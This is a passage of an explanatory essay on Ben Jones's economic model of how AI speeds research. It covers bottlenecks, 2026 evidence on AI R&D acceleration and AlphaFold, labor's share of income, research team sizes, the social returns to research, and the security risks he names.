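The results depend heavily on θ. If θ is −1/2, AI needs to take over only about 30 percent of human tasks for tenfold progress, but if θ is −2, it needs to take over about 68 percent. Jones estimates θ from human teammates. He acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same principles apply to machines. That may be true, but a person and a program can divide up a project in ways that two people cannot.

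He offers other reasons to think θ is low. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to. Microscopes and telescopes improved human sight almost without limit, but biologists still struggle with cancer and astronomers with dark matter. These cases suggest strong bottlenecks, though nobody has a good measure of how fast understanding grows. Jones proposes experiments that would vary the quality of individual tasks, whether people or AI perform them, and measure the effect on the result.

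The model also holds the budget, wages and machine prices fixed. This is reasonable for a single laboratory, which can hire more people without affecting what researchers earn, but less so for the whole world, because researchers take years to train. If their supply could not grow at all, the money saved by perfect machines would only raise researchers' pay. The 2.25 would fall to 1.5, and tenfold progress would require AI to take over about 61 percent of human tasks. Larger budgets could speed progress, however, and governments and companies may spend more on research if each dollar buys more progress.

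In a published comment on the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall questioned how far the automation share would rise. She pointed out that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work. Jones accepts this and says new tools can create new tasks for people. When a detector records millions of collisions, for example, someone has to decide which are worth studying. So even if AI took over half of today's research tasks, its share could end up below half once people have new tasks to do.

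All these factors apply to the first burst of progress. Jones expects the gain to fade for outcomes such as economic growth, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

### The evidence of 2026

Jones named pure mathematics as a field where a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. AI research is a harder case because it also requires coding and experiments that need a great deal of computing power. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised the group. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of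 the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

A doubling is far less than a tenfold gain, and the figures for coding suggest that bottlenecks partly explain the difference. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note that some METR colleagues disagree with, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher accomplishes. That gain could be much less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

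Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments that test their ideas. Counting that extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. Jones's fixed budget leaves out this response. Tadepalli's main formula multiplies labor by computing power, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. This corresponds to θ = 0, a weaker bottleneck than in Jones's median field. Doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, and adding more labor can keep speeding it up without limit.

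METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Jones's model cannot test this because it shows what a given level of AI does for research but leaves out how faster AI research would raise that level.

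Evidence from biology fits his expectations better. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) examined what laboratories did after DeepMind released AlphaFold2. Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000, while AlphaFold2 predicts it almost for free. Mohnen and Gans linked 530,495 proteins to the public archive of experimental structures and compared proteins with confident predictions to those without. Laboratories deposited 41 percent more structures for a protein fully covered by confident predictions than they otherwise would have. The predictions made experiments more useful instead of replacing them, but the increase was far less than tenfold.

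The study gives less support to his hallway metaphor, because researchers mostly used the new labels to explore rooms they had already entered. Follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 percent. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and the unsolved proteins that laboratories did attempt tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Other researchers are more hopeful because they found, in the same archive, that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after the program's release. The direction of the change is therefore still in dispute. In either case, Jones's model has a single measure of progress, which does not separate work on new subjects from more detail about old ones.

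Historical data also suggest strong bottlenecks in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. This supports Ben Jones's view that the share of tasks automated matters more than how well machines do a few of them. Their bottlenecks are also stronger than his, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3. But they obtained the history of automation by asking ChatGPT to judge, task by task, what machines could do in each period, a step they call heroic.

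In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

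## What does he expect AI to mean for workers, research teams and public policy?

Jones thinks that the tasks that hold back growth also protect workers' pay, because people have to spend their money on whatever stays scarce. "Bottlenecks save labor," he told a San Francisco Fed audience in April 2026. He had made the case at length a month earlier in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). The payments company Block had just announced it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. Jones argued that if AI is going to take over workers' tasks, they should hope it does those tasks far better than they can.

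This is Baumol's cost disease from the workers' side. A better machine makes its output cheaper, which leaves people more to spend on work that machines cannot do. Farming employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2 percent now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4, because people have to drive the trucks and stock the shelves. Computers are everywhere, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP. Jones expects something similar in health care, where AI may make diagnosis cheap but patients will still need surgeons and nurses.

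The argument about prices requires competition, because a company that saves money by using AI passes the saving on only if rivals force it to. Jones acknowledged that a monopolist, such as a drug maker with a patent, can keep its prices high. He considers it an open question who will profit most from AI. Freely available models are close behind the leading ones and the price of using a model is falling, which favors the businesses that use AI over the few that build it. Companies with valuable data of their own may also do well.

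### More automation or better machines

The theory behind the article comes from Jones and Liu (2024). *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* separates two kinds of progress in machines. The labor share falls when machines take over more tasks, but it rises when they get better at tasks they already do, because their output becomes so cheap that people spend less on it in total. If the two kinds of progress keep pace, the labor share stays constant even though machines do more and more, but it falls if automation is faster.

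Jones gives a formula in his 2025 paper that shows both effects. It describes labor's share of research spending, not of national income, but the logic is the same. With θ, the strength of bottlenecks, at −1, labor's share is

1 / [1 + γ / ((1 − γ)√*C*)],

where γ is the automation share and *C* is the machines' cost advantage, or how much more work a dollar buys from machines than from people. As an illustration, suppose machines do 80 percent of the tasks.

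| Machines' cost advantage | Labor's share of spending | Progress per dollar, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same cost as people) | 20% | 1 time |
| 16 | 50% | 6 times |
| 100 | 71% | 13 times |
| 10,000 | 96% | 23 times |

In the first row, four fifths of the money goes to machines without producing any extra progress. By the third row, labor has recovered most of its share, and the budget is much more productive.

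By the same formula, machines may have to improve greatly to keep labor's share from falling as they take over more tasks. If machines with a cost advantage of 100 do half the tasks, labor gets 91 percent. If they then do 80 percent of the tasks, labor's share drops to 71 percent, and the cost advantage would have to reach 1,600 to bring it back to 91 percent.

All of this depends on strong bottlenecks. If θ were 0, as in Tadepalli's formula for AI research, labor would get 20 percent however good the machines became. If θ were above 0, better machines would reduce labor's share, because people would buy so much more of the cheap output that total spending on it rose. With Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the American economy, about −2.3, workers would do better, getting 86 percent at a cost advantage of 100.

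### When workers could lose

One of Jones's three exceptions to his optimism is AI that is only slightly better than people, which could eliminate jobs without making anything much cheaper, while taking a large share of total spending. On the podcast that KQED distributes, the host described call centers whose AI serves customers worse than the old staff did but saves the company a little money, and Jones agreed that this was the nightmare. He thinks larger savings are more likely, because computers are fast and electricity is cheaper than wages. He estimates that a smartphone can do 500 billion multiplications in the minute a person needs to do one, at about 1/5,000 of the cost.

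However, markets don't make companies wait for machines that good. In his 2025 model, a laboratory adopts a machine as soon as it costs no more than a person for the same work. Automation can therefore begin in the range that is worst for workers, and how they fare afterwards depends a lot on how quickly the machine improves.

Displacement may also come too fast for workers to find other jobs, or leave them with worse ones. Jones's example is the Captain Swing riots of 1830. English farm laborers who had lost their main winter work to threshing machines smashed the machines, burned buildings and threatened landowners. There were few or no riots in areas with more jobs outside farming. The laborers were also very poor, had lost access to common land through enclosure, and could not vote. Jones concludes that people's response to automation depends largely on whether they have other work available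 and political rights.

He told KQED that governments can help by retraining workers, keeping the labor market flexible and compensating those who lose out. He also warned against letting established businesses block new technology, since that would stop growth. He acknowledged that moving is hard, because people in a rural area whose main employer closes would probably have to leave their families and home region for a new job.

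The labor share is also less steady than Jones suggests. He writes that American workers still get about two thirds of national income, but by a Bureau of Labor Statistics measure their share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. That decline came before ChatGPT, and economists blame globalization and changes in market structure as well as technology. Still, the decline makes it harder to treat a stable labor share as the normal result of automation.

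Jones's last exception is full automation. If machines did everything better than people, the machines' owners would receive nearly all income. He adds in a footnote to the AI Frontiers article that workers might still live better than before. A shoemaker competing with machines would earn less per pair, but everything the shoemaker bought would be cheaper. The main danger would be extreme inequality, and governments would have to decide how to share the output.

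He hopes politics would adapt, as it did after the Swing riots, which added to the pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832. That precedent is not very comforting, because the Act gave votes to much of the middle class but not to the laborers who had rioted.

Jones thinks full automation is far off because machines would have to excel at all physical work as well as all thinking, and people would have to want robots to serve them in almost everything. He doubts that robots will soon insert IV lines or change hospital sheets. He presents this as his own impression and cites no data on how fast robots are improving.

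### A labor share that falls to zero

In *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee reach a much less favorable conclusion about labor's share of income, one that doesn't depend on a breakthrough in AI. They start from the fact that people can keep buying copies of a machine but can't copy themselves. As capital accumulates, people become scarce relative to machines, which gives employers a reason to automate more tasks. Labor's share then converges to zero.

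Ray and Mookherjee's account challenges Jones's argument at its strongest point. He expects bottleneck tasks to pay well because they need people, but high pay also makes them worth automating. In his formula, labor keeps its share only if machines improve fast enough to offset each new round of automation. In Ray and Mookherjee's account, ordinary saving and investment are enough to keep automation going.

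The two sides disagree less about living standards. Ray and Mookherjee find that displacement would be gradual and that real wages could rise indefinitely, even as capital owners' income grew so much faster that workers' share of total income disappeared.

A stable labor share can also hide large differences among workers. Jones told KQED that since the 1970s highly educated professionals have received much of the growth in American incomes, while the median household has gained relatively little. AI could narrow that gap if it mainly automates professional work. He also worries that the owners of AI companies will capture too much of the gains from AI.

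### Will research teams shrink?

Jones expects AI to make research teams smaller, other things being equal. AI can supply some of the expertise that a specialist now gets from teammates, and it is available at any hour and doesn't need to be credited. He now uses AI for some of the tasks he used to give a research assistant. New companies may likewise need fewer founders and employees. In April 2026 he said he had heard that research teams were already shrinking, but he called this hearsay.

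Evidence appeared that summer in Matsui (2026), *Return of the solo author*, which examined more than 300 million works in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research. The share of papers with a single author had declined for decades, but the decline stopped or partly reversed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The trend shifted toward solo work in 23 of 26 fields, though the solo share began to rise in only 11. In most fields the average number of authors per paper also stopped growing or fell.

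The differences between fields support Jones's explanation. Solo work recovered strongly in computer science, mathematics and psychology, where coauthors often write, code or analyze data. It barely changed in chemistry and physics, which depend more on laboratories and large instruments. But Matsui could not observe who used AI, and many of the papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed. Among journals and other outlets that OpenAlex covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, solo authorship was still declining, though much more slowly.

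The new solo papers give less support to Jones's hope that AI will widen what one person can do. Researchers who published alone after 2022 stayed close to their earlier subjects, and their papers covered a 23 percent narrower range than papers by researchers who published with others. They seem to be taking a smaller part of what they once did in teams and finishing it alone.

AI may also be changing how teams divide their work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examines 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The journal asks authors to state who did what, using 14 standard roles such as software, data curation and supervision. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each kind of task than expected from the earlier trend, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Each researcher also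 did a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with coauthors.

The changes were concentrated in new teams and were much smaller in teams whose members had all worked together before, so the full effect on science may take years to appear. These results come from one journal, and the release date is only a rough marker for the use of AI.

Some teams may even grow. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites one study that found smaller teams among authors who are not native English speakers, and another that found AI-related resources shifting toward larger teams. AI can replace a coauthor who mainly edits the English or cleans the data, but large laboratories may be better able to use it for projects that were once too ambitious.

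### What a dollar of research returns

If AI replaces some paid help, the same budget can support more projects. Jones welcomes this because he thinks society spends far too little on research. His main evidence is a calculation of the social return to research, which he did with Lawrence Summers, his former boss at the Treasury.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, ask what would happen if a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, but it would reach every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit per dollar is therefore

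ρ = (*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*).

Here *g* is the growth in income per person that research produces, *r* is the discount rate, which converts future benefits into today's money, and *x*/*y* is research spending as a share of GDP. For the United States, they use 1.8 percent for *g*, 5 percent for *r* and 2.7 percent for *x*/*y*. A permanent 1.8 percent gain is worth 36 percent of a year's GDP today (1.8 / 0.05). Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives an average return of $13.30 per dollar of research.

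Case studies tend to pick successful inventions, a problem this method avoids because national spending includes the failures. National growth also includes benefits to imitators, customers and later inventors. But the baseline attributes all growth in income per person to research, so Jones and Summers test how much other assumptions change the result.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
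|---|---|
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include net private investment, such as new equipment | $5.30 |
| Costs include all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.00 |
| Growth is 0.65 points higher because official figures overstate inflation | $18.10 |
| Benefits include a conservative value for longer lives | $15.80 |

They conservatively estimate about $5 and say it is hard to get below $4. Jones put it slightly more strongly in his April 2026 talk, saying "at least $5". The figure could be lower if much of growth comes from improvements that cost nothing, such as workers gradually finding better ways to do their jobs. If such improvements account for half of growth, the $4 estimate falls to $2, which is still twice what the research costs.

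A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know what the next dollar would return, which may be less than the average. Using growth models that allow for this, Jones and Summers estimate that return at between $3.70 and $11.40 before the other adjustments. The lowest figure assumes that extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, so that doubling research effort raises its output by only 17 percent. To avoid a shortage of talent, they suggest more immigration, better education and more chances for young people to encounter careers in invention.

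Markets underinvest in research because the people who pay for it receive only part of the benefit. The problem is worst in basic science, which often produces a paper rather than something to sell. Einstein's general relativity later became essential to GPS, but no investor in 1915 could have charged for that use. So governments and philanthropists have to fund much of basic science, and Jones thinks they spend too little partly because voters do not see how much their living standards depend on this research.

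AI could ease the shortage by doing tasks such as coding more cheaply, so the same money and scientists produce more. That would not be a good reason to cut research budgets. In Jones's 2025 model, progress at first rises in proportion to spending, so if AI doubles the progress each dollar buys, it also doubles the value of an additional dollar.

### The dangers he names

Jones is more worried about security than about the economy. Answering a question after his San Francisco talk, he said AI might help small groups build bioweapons, or help hackers attack the financial system by finding flaws in its software. He also mentioned autonomous weapons, and feared that great-power rivalry would make AI harder to regulate internationally. He called the risks "possibly quite large" but did not estimate them or propose rules to reduce them, and his remarks on them are much less developed than his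 work on growth.

Jones's 2025 paper and his 2026 article on workers do not address AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The paper discusses superintelligence only in terms of how much it could speed up research, and it assumes that machines do the tasks people give them. It comes closest to alignment when it discusses mistakes. Where one error can ruin a project, Jones expects people and AI to spend more effort checking results. If AI could reliably check its own work, it could take over more research tasks with less human supervision.
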